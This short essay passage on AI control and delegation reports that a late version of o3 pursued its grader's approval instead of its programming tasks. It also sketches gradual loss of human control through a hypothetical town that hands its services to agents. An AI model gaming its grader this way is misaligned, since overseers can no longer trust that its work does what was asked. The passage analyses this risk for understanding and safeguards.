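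Training also weakens the reassurance that people choose an AI system's goals. The developers of o3 gave it programming tasks, but a late version pursued its grader's approval. Users decide what they ask a system to do, but its training determines whether it pursues that goal or something that has usually accompanied it. Højmark and colleagues needed a fairly elaborate experiment to begin finding out which.

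People can also lose control without any system resisting them. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how people might gradually hand over more decisions and come to depend on the systems that make them. Suppose a town gives its bus timetable, purchasing and hiring to separate agents, each with a goal that the council wrote. After fifteen years, nobody on the staff remembers how to schedule a bus. The council still sets every goal, and in Ferreira's terms it still holds a mandate over every agent because it may withdraw any task, but if it withdrew the timetable, the buses would stop. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation alone doesn't amount to a loss of control, since people may keep effective decision rights and ways of replacing the systems. For the town, that would mean paying a few people to schedule buses by hand now and then, even though the agent does it better.
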